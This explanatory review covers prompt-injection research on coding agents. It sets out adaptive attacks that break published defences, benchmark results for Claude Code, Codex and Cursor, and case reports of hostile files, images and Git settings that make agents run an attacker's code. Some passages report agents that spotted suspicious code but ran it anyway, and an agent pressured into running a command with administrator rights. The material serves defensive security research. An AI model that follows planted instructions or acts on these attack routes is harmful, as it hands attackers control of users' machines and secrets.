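A fixed attack uses text written before the test, often before the defence existed, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared the two on twelve published defences. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the others target prompt injection. Most had been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

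Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to set untrusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks such as banking and booking travel, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained against known attacks to resist prompt injection, did no better, with fixed attacks succeeding 2 percent of the time and adaptive attacks 96 percent.

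The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had a lot of computing power, and against several detectors they could see how suspicious the detector rated each attempt. A real attacker might lack these advantages. But an attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time even when the attackers knew nothing about how it worked, and 95 percent of the time when they had full knowledge.

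Newer training methods have narrowed the gap considerably. Two of them train the model to respond to a text containing an attack as it would if the attack weren't there. The developers insert the attacks themselves during training, so they also have the clean text. In *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the model responds to the attacked text, and a frozen copy of the model, given only the clean text, scores each token of that response. This discourages tokens that carry out the attack's instructions while preserving the rest of the answer.

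| Defence | Test tasks | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | about 1% | over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | SEP | 28.9% | 94.0% | Peng and colleagues |
| SecOPD | SEP | 1.3% | 9.0% | Peng and colleagues |

The other method, from *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), also trains the model on strong attacks that an automated search finds during training. With 800 attempts per AgentDojo task, an attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded on 8.8 percent of tasks against a model trained this way, compared with 78.8 percent against Meta-SecAlign.

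*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) reports a similar improvement from marking the origin of text inside the network, as ASIDE does. Its design cut the success rate of two adaptive attacks by more than a factor of ten, even though the attacker had full access to the model's weights. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds because both attacks used gradients calculated inside the network, and Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks less reliable than attacks that work directly on the text.

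So trained defences no longer all collapse under adaptive attack. But Peng and colleagues say they haven't solved prompt injection and that stronger attacks may break their model. SecOPD and SecPO both assume that the software can identify which text is untrusted. The SecPO paper also leaves out cases where the model should follow instructions in the data because they fit the user's request, such as legitimate set-up steps in a README.

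### Google DeepMind's test of current models

By autumn 2026, people were struggling to make prompt injection work against the best models. Attacks collected in a public competition, the GraySwan Arena, succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these low rates meant that the problem was solved.

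The Google DeepMind team built 100 scenarios in which a model uses simulated tools for a user, and one tool returns text written by an attacker who wants the model to take an unrelated action. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the model to record a particular set of blood pressure and heart rate readings. An attack counts as successful only if the model calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details. Sixteen AI agents worked together to find a text that succeeded, sharing a limit of 320 attempts per scenario.

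Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted the attack in 87 percent of scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts and in 66 percent at the full budget of roughly twice as many. The number of scenarios in which the attack succeeded rose from 13 to 34, with no sign of levelling off. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34 percent of scenarios at 150 attempts and in 10 percent at the full budget. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only 1 percent at the full budget.

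These figures don't directly measure the risk of opening a hostile project in a coding agent. The goals were random and harmless, and the model might have refused an obviously harmful command. The team chose such goals to test whether models obey planted instructions at all, and they point out that an attacker can sometimes combine harmless-looking steps to produce a harmful result.

The models also called simple tools and had no shell, the command line through which a coding agent can run almost any program. A real attack on an agent with a shell could be easier than the test, because the shell gives the attacker many more ways to reach a goal, or harder, because a strange command may look more suspicious than an unnecessary health record.

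The researchers also switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. In a smaller experiment with these protections on, their method succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, an older model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the protections, because the attacker was also weaker, had only 25 attempts, and pursued openly malicious goals.

Finally, the attackers could try hundreds of texts on the same scenario, with the same user request, and see a score for each. By contrast, someone who publishes a malicious README doesn't know what each user will ask or what else the agent will have read. The study doesn't show how well a text developed for one request works on another.

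### What "robust" means when the attacker can keep trying

A model that resists almost every attempt can still be broken on many tasks if attackers keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. OpenAI's paid attackers succeeded in only 0.4 percent of attempts against the trained model, but they made about 52 attempts per task, which by this formula gives a 19 percent chance of breaking a task. The actual figure was lower, at 11.7 percent, presumably because some tasks were much harder to break than others.

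A model's robustness depends on how well the attacker learns from failed attempts, as well as on the number of attempts. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in the first 150 attempts when the attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it resisted only 87 percent when the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73 percent of attacks from a copy of itself and 34 percent from Gemini 4 Argon. A model can therefore become less robust after its release, even if it doesn't change, because attackers get access to better models.

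Anyone who claims that a model is robust should therefore report who attacked it, how many attempts the attackers had, what feedback they got, and what they were trying to make the model do. "Resists 66 percent" means that the DeepMind attackers failed to find a working text for 66 of the 100 scenarios within their budget. The other 34 percent is not the share of people who will be compromised if they open a hostile file. A text that worked once in an attacker's rehearsals may fail when a user's agent reads it.

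Fixed tests are still useful for finding weak models and for estimating protection against attackers who reuse old text. A good result on them is only weak evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts. Even a strong adaptive test can't prove that a defence works. According to Nasr and colleagues, it can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Kurakin and colleagues suggest that defences shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone.

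## Experiments on complete coding agents given hostile files

The models in Google DeepMind's test had a few simulated tools and no shell. Whether a hostile file compromises a real computer also depends on the harness, the user's request, and the other software the agent starts. Several groups have therefore tested complete products, including Codex and Claude Code, on material they had poisoned themselves. The attack success rates ranged from 0 to 84 percent.

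### AIShellJack in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) reported the first large test of this kind, using software called AIShellJack. The assistants mentioned earlier that searched for SSH keys and installed scheduled jobs were hijacked in these experiments.

The attacker in AIShellJack controls a rule file, which is a set of project instructions, similar to CLAUDE.md, that tells an agent how to write code. Developers often download these files from public collections. The researchers paired five popular rule files with five open-source projects, then planted an instruction, or payload, in the rule file. They wrote 314 payloads based on a library of tests for security software, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real attackers do.

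In each test, a script opened the project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rule file. Both products had permission to run any command without asking.

When Cursor chose the model automatically, it ran commands that matched the attacker's aim in 66.9 to 84.1 percent of tests, depending on the project. In a comparison of products and models on one of the projects, Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 41.1 percent.

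This measure of success was generous because it counted commands that only partly matched the expected one. The researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that 89.6 percent of the successful attacks had fully carried out the payload's instructions. If the same share held across all the tests, a stricter measure would lower the top rate from 84 to about 75 percent. The researchers also ran each test only once.

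An attack can fail because the agent recognises the payload or because it overlooks it. With Copilot and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent ran only harmless commands in 44.9 percent of tests. The researchers didn't record the agents' reasoning, so the results don't show which explanation applies.

The wording of the attack mattered much more than the wording of the user's request. In a smaller experiment with 20 payloads, between 15 and 19 succeeded however the researchers phrased the request. When they changed the text around the payloads, one version succeeded only once and another never succeeded. The headline rates therefore depend a lot on one particular wording of the attack.

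The study showed that planted text could make widely used products run an attacker's commands. However, the products and models it tested are now more than a year old, and a rule file is an unusually good place for an attacker to plant text because its purpose is to give the agent instructions.

### CIPR: poisoned projects and everyday requests

The AIShellJack payloads were instructions to the agent, but in *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted working code and tested how much the user's request affects the outcome. Their benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), uses 20 real open-source projects written in Python, JavaScript, C or Java. The attacker can change any file in the project, for example by taking over a contributor's account, but doesn't know what the user will ask or how the user's computer is set up.

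The planted code read a secret on the test machine and tried to send it to a server run by the researchers. An attack counted as successful only if the secret reached the server. The researchers also used a language model to check the record of each run for an explicit warning about the code or a refusal to run it. On a sample of 192 runs, the model's labels gave the same overall warning rate as the human reviewers' labels.

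The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4. In each run, the user asked it to do one of four things: install and run the project, run its tests and make sure they pass, fix a reported bug, or add a requested feature. The planted code was in a build configuration file for the installation request and in a test file for the other three. The researchers used four phrasings of each request, three sets of standing instructions and two ways of placing the code, so there were 20 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,920 runs.

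| Request | Secret leaked (95% interval) | Agent gave a warning | Task completed with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% (41.1–50.0) | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Prepare the environment | 24.9% (21.2–28.9) | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% (11.9–18.2) | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% (6.4–11.5) | 1.3% | 44.7% |

A user who asked for the tests would often have seen nothing wrong. Codex completed this task in 68.7 percent of runs, and in about half of those it also leaked the secret.

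Zhu and colleagues think the request changes how the agent interprets the code it reads. They compare two runs on the same JavaScript project. When Codex was preparing the environment, it treated the configuration file as something to check and warned about a suspicious step before running it. When it was running the tests, it treated the poisoned test file as part of the testing tools and kept fixing and rerunning the tests without comment.

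This is plausible, but the planted code was in a different file in each case, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison between running tests and fixing a bug is cleaner because the planted code was in a test file both times.

The rate for bug fixes was probably low because Codex ran less of the project. Caution doesn't seem to explain it, since Codex gave a warning in only 1.3 percent of those runs. Very short requests also lowered the leak rate, from 25.8 to 20.5 percent across all tasks, and the warning rate fell slightly too. In one firmware project, a normal request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, which reached the planted code, while a terse version led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, which didn't.

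Telling the agent to be careful helped only a little. One set of standing instructions contained general programming advice, and another added security rules, such as not running unverified code. The security rules raised the warning rate from 10.1 to 14.8 percent, but Zhu and colleagues found that the warning often came after the code had already run. The leak rate was 22.3 percent with the security rules, 25.5 percent with the general advice alone, and 22.6 percent with no added instructions. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

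The results varied between tasks. With security rules, the leak rate was lower than with no added instructions when Codex prepared the environment (about 19 percent instead of 30), but higher when it fixed bugs (about 12 percent instead of 4). Each figure comes from roughly 160 runs, and the version with security rules also included the general advice, so it's hard to say what caused these differences.

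### What CIPR shows about the second and third routes

None of the planted code was addressed to the model, so ignoring instructions in files would not have been enough to prevent the leaks.

Most of the leaks seem to have happened through the third route, automatic execution. Codex ran the tests because the user had asked for them, and the test runner executed the attacker's code. The best evidence comes from runs in which Codex never read the planted file. The published percentages for runs without added instructions imply that this happened in 44 of the 159 test runs, and that the secret leaked in 12 of those 44. When preparing the environment, Codex didn't read the file in 22 of 162 runs, and the secret leaked in 11 of those. Being better at recognising suspicious code would not have prevented these leaks unless Codex had also read everything first.

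Codex read the file in the other 115 test runs, but the secret still leaked in 59 of them. The percentages don't show whether Codex read the file before or after the code ran, so some of these leaks may also have been automatic.

The second route, in which a file misleads the model about what the task requires, is harder to find in these results. One pair of runs on a Java project resembles it. When the request was clearly written, Codex identified the planted code as an attempt to steal data and removed it. In the other run, the same request was vague and misspelt, and Codex took the code as a sign that Java was missing. It installed Java and continued with the build, and the secret leaked. This example may be a fluke, because the leak rate across all runs was almost the same for misspelt requests (26.5 percent) as for normally worded ones (25.8 percent).

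The agents in CIPR could do anything without approval. Codex's usual sandbox blocks network access and would presumably have stopped this leak, but the planted code could still have damaged the project folder.

Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other combinations of product and model, without added instructions. Codex with GPT-5.5 leaked the secret in 23.0 percent of runs, about the same as with GPT-5.4. OpenCode, an open-source harness, also used GPT-5.4 but leaked the secret in only 7.7 percent of runs, so the harness seems to matter a lot. Running tests led to the most leaks in every combination.

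Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest leak rate, at 6.6 percent. But according to the same results, it completed none of its 610 tasks, while Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 36.8 percent. Either the completion test didn't work for Claude Code or the agent kept stopping early. If it stopped early, it would have had fewer chances to run the planted code, so the 6.6 percent is weak evidence that it resists attacks.

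### AutoRedClaw: thirty injection cases

In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied planted instructions. They used a language model to invent realistic tasks, attacks on those tasks, and the files and web pages needed to carry out those attacks. Most of their work concerns personal assistants such as OpenClaw, but they also tested Codex and Claude Code with their default settings.

Thirty of their cases are standard indirect prompt injections. The user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of meeting notes, and the attacker controls an email, file or web page that the agent needs to read. The attacker doesn't know the user's private information or the agent's hidden instructions. After each run, software checks the files and application records for the harmful change. The attack worked in 23.3 percent of cases for Codex with GPT-5.4 and in 16.7 percent for Claude Code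 with Sonnet 4.5.

With 30 cases, this is seven successes against five, which doesn't show that either product is safer. Claude Code also completed fewer of the user's tasks, 36.7 percent compared with 70 percent for Codex.

The selection of cases makes these rates hard to interpret. Li and colleagues first tried each case on another agent and kept it only if the attack worked. This is a sensible way to build a difficult test, but it means that the 23.3 percent success rate covers only attacks that had already worked on that other agent. In the older AgentDojo tests, at most 1 percent of attacks succeeded against the same two models.

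The study also included attacks that outlast the session. In one group of 30 cases, material that the agent read during a task was designed to make the agent add the attacker's rule to its own instruction file, which it would load again in future. This worked in 76.7 percent of cases for Codex and 43.3 percent for Claude Code. In another group, the attacker's rule was already in the instruction file, as it could be in a downloaded project with its own AGENTS.md. Codex carried out the harmful action in 63.3 percent of these cases and Claude Code in 13.3 percent.

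### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The lowest rates come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and published in August 2026. Trajectory Labs built 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios without showing them to Anthropic, and tried each ten times on the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm to the user, such as stolen data, financial fraud or stolen login details.

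| Agent | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models (average) | Bypass mode | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

In both products, attacks succeeded less often when an automated check was on. But the model made a bigger difference, and Claude Code without the check resisted attacks much better than Codex with it. If the 0.09 percent success rate is an average over the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

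These are very good results for Claude Code, but there are several reasons to be careful with them. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't revise them for the models in the table, so these models weren't tested against adaptive attacks.

Some of the scenarios used a browser, where GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than with text. Trajectory Labs connected both products to its own browser tool, so the test left out the protections in OpenAI's and Anthropic's browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic paid for the comparison with its competitor, although it disclosed all of these limitations.

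Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit for the true rate at about 3/n, which is about 0.4 percent for 720 attempts. But these were ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are not fully independent, since an attack that fails once will probably fail again. Counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4 percent. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to those tested.

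Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about agents doing damage by accident, called Anthropic's claims big. A few weeks later, the security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a specially designed web page could get Claude Code to run an attacker's code. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. The attack worked 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small number of trials against Opus 5 in auto mode, which gives good reason to doubt that the 0 percent would hold for other attacks. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*.

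### Why the rates run from 0 to 84 percent

The Trajectory Labs test and wunderwuzzi's attack used the same model in the same mode, so neither the model nor the mode can explain the gap between 0 and 80 percent. The most obvious difference is that wunderwuzzi set out to break this product, while Trajectory Labs reused attacks it had developed against something else.

In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by studying the target and learning from failed attempts. They poisoned software projects and tried to steal data through a coding agent based on a DeepSeek model. A single attempt, made without studying the project or the agent, succeeded 2.9 percent of the time. When their attack software could study both and learn from its failures, the rate rose to 76.5 percent, and data-theft attacks took only about eight trials per project. The same method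 succeeded against Claude Code in 65 percent of cases, averaged over four kinds of harm.

Attacks also become less effective when reused on a different agent. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code with poisoned projects that had stolen data through other agents, and 32.3 percent worked. Projects developed against Claude Code worked on the other agents 78.6 percent of the time. A low success rate for reused attacks may therefore depend as much on which agent they were developed against as on the resistance of the agent being tested.

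An attack's success also depends on what the attacker plants and where. A model can learn to distrust an instruction on a web page, but the same instruction in a rule file looks like something the user wants. CIPR used planted code and Trajectory Labs used planted instructions, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

The studies also used different settings. AIShellJack and CIPR let the agents run everything without approval, AutoRedClaw used the default settings, and Trajectory Labs compared modes. None of the four had a person review the agent's commands or compared the same agent with and without a sandbox, although *HarnessSecurity-Bench* does examine what the products' security mechanisms contribute. In the Trajectory Labs test, the attack success rate against Codex fell by more than two thirds when the mode changed from full access to auto-review, so success rates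 are hard to interpret unless the mode is reported. Automated checks don't stop every attack. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports one that worked on Claude Code in auto mode with several models, including Sonnet 5, which had resisted every attempt in the Trajectory Labs evaluation.

Finally, the studies measure success differently. AIShellJack counted commands that partly matched the attacker's aim, while CIPR counted only secrets that reached the server. Li and colleagues excluded attacks that had failed on their first agent, which raised their success rates. Some studies calculate rates per payload, and others per project, scenario or attempt.

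The 84 percent from 2025 and the 0 percent from 2026 come from different attacks, products, permissions and definitions of success, so the fall does not establish a trend. Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions, which probably explains part of the Trajectory Labs results. But no group has run the same up-to-date attacks on both generations of agents.

### From a success rate to a user's risk

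Suppose an agent really does fall for only 0.09 percent of hostile files, the average rate for Claude Code in bypass mode. This is fewer than one in a thousand. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also works for repeated encounters, where p is the chance that one hostile file succeeds and n is the number of hostile files the agent examines. For 1,000 independent encounters:

1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.41 = 0.59

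So there is about a 59 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds.

Few people will ever open 1,000 hostile files, so the calculation better fits a large company, or an attacker who gets the same file to 1,000 people. It also makes the strong assumption that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. If everyone uses the same model and opens the same file, the attack may work on most of them or on none.

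A single user's risk depends largely on h, the share of projects that are hostile. If the user opens m projects in an agent, and each hostile project has a chance p of compromising the computer, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − hp)ᵐ. When this chance is small, it is roughly m × h × p.

The next table compares 1,000 encounters with hostile projects to 1,000 projects of which, on average, one is hostile. That rate is invented for illustration.

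| Chance that one hostile project succeeds | All 1,000 projects hostile | One in 1,000 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (Claude Code, bypass mode, Trajectory Labs) | 59% | 0.09% |
| 5.83% (Codex, auto-review, Trajectory Labs) | almost 100% | 5.7% |
| 45.5% (Codex running tests, CIPR) | almost 100% | 37% |

The last column shows a tiny risk to the user if the agent resists nearly every attack, and a substantial one if it often runs hostile code. The same person could be in the first row when summarising web pages and the last row when running tests, so one overall success rate for an agent isn't enough to work out the risk.

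Nobody knows h for the files that people actually open. One of the few available figures is for skills, which are packages of instructions that users download to give an agent new abilities. According to Liu and colleagues, Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public collections and found critical security issues in 13.4 percent. Not every security issue is an attack, and skills may well be worse than ordinary software projects. Even so, hostile files are probably much more common than one in a thousand in some places.

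The share of hostile files, h, also depends on why someone is using the agent. A developer who only opens the projects of a few well-known organisations may go years without meeting a hostile file. For someone who asks an agent to check suspicious downloads, h could be close to 1, so the first column of risks applies. At CIPR's 45.5 percent, two hostile projects give a 70 percent chance of at least one leak.

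## Case reports in which examining or opening files ran an attacker's code

Security researchers publish case reports more often than success rates. They build one attack, get it to work on a named product, and describe what happened. Even one success proves that a file can make that version of the agent run an attacker's program, so its defences don't always stop such files. But case reports can't establish how often an attack works. Researchers choose which attacks to publish and seldom count the failures, so ten successes could come from ten attempts or from a thousand.

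A single success is more informative for automatic execution than for the other two routes. Ordinary software that starts a planted program should do so every time someone opens the same folder with the same software version and settings, while a model that runs the program once may refuse it the next time. The report still doesn't show how many people will open such a folder.

### Planted instructions in an image

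BlackBoxAI is a coding agent available as a VS Code extension. In November 2025, a researcher at the security company ERNW tested version 3.5 on a Linux virtual machine. Insinuator's *BlackBoxAI*, which ERNW published on its blog in March 2026, says the researcher chose the extension mainly because it had more than 4.7 million installs.

The researcher first acted as the user and tried to get the agent to reveal its built-in instructions. Simple requests failed, so the product had some protection against a hostile user, but a less direct request worked. The instructions described the agent's tools, which helped the researcher write the next attack.

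The researcher then took the role of an outsider who controls only a file, in this case a picture containing written instructions. When the agent analysed the picture, it converted the instructions to text and followed them, downloading a program from the researcher's server and running it. The program opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's computer. Those commands had the rights of the account running VS Code. According to the post, the same instructions could also go in a PDF or Python code.

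Analysing a picture doesn't require running any code, and this one would have been harmless in an ordinary image viewer. This case is the clearest example of the first route because the planted text was unrelated to the user's task.

The researcher also tried to get administrator rights. BlackBoxAI treated commands that needed them as suspicious, and most attempts failed. An attack that blamed the agent for not doing its job worked much better. The agent apologised and ran the command, but the program didn't start because of a mistake in the researcher's setup. After several more attempts, the agent found and corrected the mistake, then ran the program with full administrator rights. The post acknowledges that an attacker would normally also need the user to enter the administrator password at some point.

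ERNW tried to report this by writing to three email addresses and contacting the company's account on X, which replied once, with another address. Nobody responded to the report itself. After more than two months, ERNW told the company it was going to publish. The attacks still worked on the latest version of the extension in the month the post came out.

The post doesn't give a success rate or name the model the extension used. It recommends that agents require human approval by default, which suggests that the attack ran without it. The number of installs may overstate how many people were at risk, since it may include many who tried the extension and stopped. The result applies to one product, whose maker didn't respond to security reports. The tests of Claude Code and Codex suggest that recent models would resist such blunt instructions more often.

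### Friendly Fire: a security review that ran the hostile program

Attackers can avoid blunt instructions by making their program look like part of the user's task. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute did this in Friendly Fire, the July 2026 demonstration in which agents reviewing a project for security problems ran its hostile code.

Researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library for looking up the coordinates of places, and added a program of their own, with documentation that presented it as part of the project's usual security checks. None of geopy's own code used the program. They then asked the agent to test the library's security. The agent read the documentation, inspected the program, judged it safe and relevant to the review, and ran it without asking the user.

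The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. The tests covered four versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.116 to 2.1.199, and Codex 0.142.4. Claude Code was in auto mode and Codex used auto-review, and neither had plug-ins or custom settings. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes.

In some runs, the newer models noticed that something was wrong but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files didn't belong to the real geopy, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program didn't match its supposed source code. A human reviewer would probably have stopped after either discovery, especially during a search for security problems. The models had the relevant information in these runs but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

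Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the program would have run with the user's privileges. It's less clear what the program could reach under Codex, because the researchers don't say whether it ran inside the sandbox. They ended their demonstration once the program had run and didn't try to break out of a sandbox.

Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so the success rate could be high or fairly low. Their result doesn't contradict the 0 percent success rate that Trajectory Labs found for Sonnet 5 in auto mode, since that test used other attacks. Milanov and Khlaaf published a copy of their project with a harmless program in place of the hostile one, so other people could measure the rate.

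### AI Now's advice, and an objection to it

The AI Now Institute recommends against using any AI agent on untrusted data if the agent can execute arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including the computer it runs on. It gives the same advice if the agent's output feeds into important decisions or into automated processes that don't check it. The advice is mainly for organisations with safety-critical operations. Milanov and Khlaaf don't think asking a person to approve each step solves the problem, because people in a hurry tend to stop checking.

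Taken literally, this rules out letting an agent run a stranger's project even on a disposable machine that holds nothing else. The demonstration doesn't support going that far, because a hostile program would have little to steal there. Milanov and Khlaaf argue that sandboxes have flaws of their own, which a hostile program can look for once it is running. This is a good reason not to rely on a sandbox completely, but a sandbox still reduces the danger because the program has to find a second flaw to escape.

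An outside expert, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI, makes a similar objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Mahammadli agrees that a model update can't fix the underlying weakness, but rejects the broader suggestion that agents are unsuitable for defensive security work. Mahammadli instead blames a common arrangement in which a single process, protected only by a classifier, handles untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, and recommends separating these powers.

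The attack in Friendly Fire required an agent that read a stranger's files and could run programs on a machine worth attacking. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented most of the harm. Mahammadli also points out that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer, since it may be better at carrying out whatever instructions it receives.

### A set-up step that fetched its code from elsewhere

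In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), who work with Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, demonstrated an attack that relies on a user asking an agent to get a project working. Unlike someone who asks for a security review of a suspicious program, this user expects the agent to run the code.

In the scenario, a user gave Claude Code a link to a new project and asked it to get the project running. Claude Code installed the required libraries, tried to use the software, and got an error message that named a set-up step, which the project's documentation also described. When Claude Code ran the step, a script fetched a command from a source the attacker controlled and executed it. This gave the attacker a reverse shell with the user's rights, including access to the passwords and keys available in that session. The set-up step displayed only two ordinary progress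 messages.

The hostile command was never in the project, so nobody could have found it by reading the files. A careful reader could still have objected to the script, which visibly ran whatever it received, so Hall and Engelbrecht's conclusion that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack is a little too strong. But keeping the command outside the project does limit what a review can establish, because the attacker could have supplied a harmless command while a security team was examining the project and replaced it the next day.

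Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a set-up command will run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. That would make some attacks easier to spot. However, a server can send one thing when the agent checks and another when the script runs, so the harness would have to run the same copy it inspected.

Their post doesn't give Claude Code's version or permission mode, the number of attempts, or any response from Anthropic. In Manual mode, the user would normally have seen an approval prompt for the set-up step, although the prompt would have looked routine. A developer who followed the same instructions by hand would also have run the attacker's code. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence that agents carry out dangerous set-up steps than that using an agent makes those steps more dangerous.

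### Code that ran before the user answered

When other software starts the hostile program, the model's judgement doesn't matter. The main protection vendors offer in this case is to have the agent ask users whether they trust a folder the first time they open it. The agent isn't supposed to apply the project's more dangerous settings until they say yes.

Several versions of Claude Code had flaws that let a project run code before the user had answered the startup trust dialog. One is listed as CVE-2025-65099 in a public catalogue of security flaws. According to MITRE's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025), it affected versions before 1.0.39 on computers with the JavaScript package manager Yarn, version 3.0 or later. Starting Claude Code in a hostile folder was enough to run the attacker's code.

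GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) explains that Claude Code checked Yarn's version at startup, and that Yarn could load plug-ins from the project during this check. Opening a stranger's project could therefore run the stranger's code. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.39, which users with automatic updates have received.

GitLab's database rates the same flaw 9.8 out of 10, or critical, while the MITRE record gives it 7.7 under a newer scoring system. Both scores reflect how much damage an attack could do and how easily, not how often attacks occur. The MITRE record also includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists the flaw's potential technical impact as "total" and its known exploitation as "none".

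Researchers found other ways around the trust question. Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, described two of them for Sonar, a company that makes code-analysis tools. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068* cover three more. Anthropic has fixed all of these:

| Fixed in Claude Code version | What a hostile project could do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.111 | Start a program before the question appeared | Adversa AI |
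| 2.0.71 | Start a program through Git, or through the project's own Claude Code settings, before the user answered | Nizry |
| 2.1.53 | Make Claude Code skip the question | Adversa AI |
| 2.1.84 | Pass for a folder that the user had already trusted | Rapid7 |

The last of these was harder to use than the others because the attacker had to know or guess the location of a folder the user had already trusted.

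### GitSpawn

One of the fixed problems came back. To find out which files have changed, coding agents run a command in the background from Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to their code. A project's Git settings can name another program for Git to start. In November 2025, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it no longer ran this command before the user had answered. But the security company Manifold found the same behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released in June 2026, as reported in The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

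Manifold published this in September as part of GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven command-line agents. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the hostile program started before the user accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code it started before the user logged in.

Three other research groups had reported the same kind of flaw in Codex, and OpenAI published records of it. In one record, OpenAI described the flaw as "allowing attacker-controlled code to run with the user's privileges". This code started without an approval prompt and outside the sandbox in which Codex normally runs the model's commands. Even a user who had left all of Codex's usual protections on could therefore have lost files or passwords.

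The attack works only if the hostile Git settings arrive with the folder. They do if someone sends the project as an archive or passes it on through a shared drive or a USB stick. An ordinary clone, the usual way to copy a project from a site like GitHub, leaves them out. The flaw is therefore more dangerous to people who examine folders that others have sent them than to programmers who only clone public projects.

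OpenAI fixed the command-line version of Codex in version 0.131.0. The agent goose has a fix in version 1.44.0, and Cursor also has a fix. Anthropic had closed one path in Claude Code by version 2.1.196, but Manifold found that a second still worked in version 2.1.252. When Manifold retested on 1 September, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build also still ran commands supplied by the project.

Nizry notes that VS Code and the JetBrains editors had the same problem with Git before coding agents did, and that their makers fixed it in versions from around the end of 2021. Agent vendors seem to have repeated the mistake when they built new products on the same tools.

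### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

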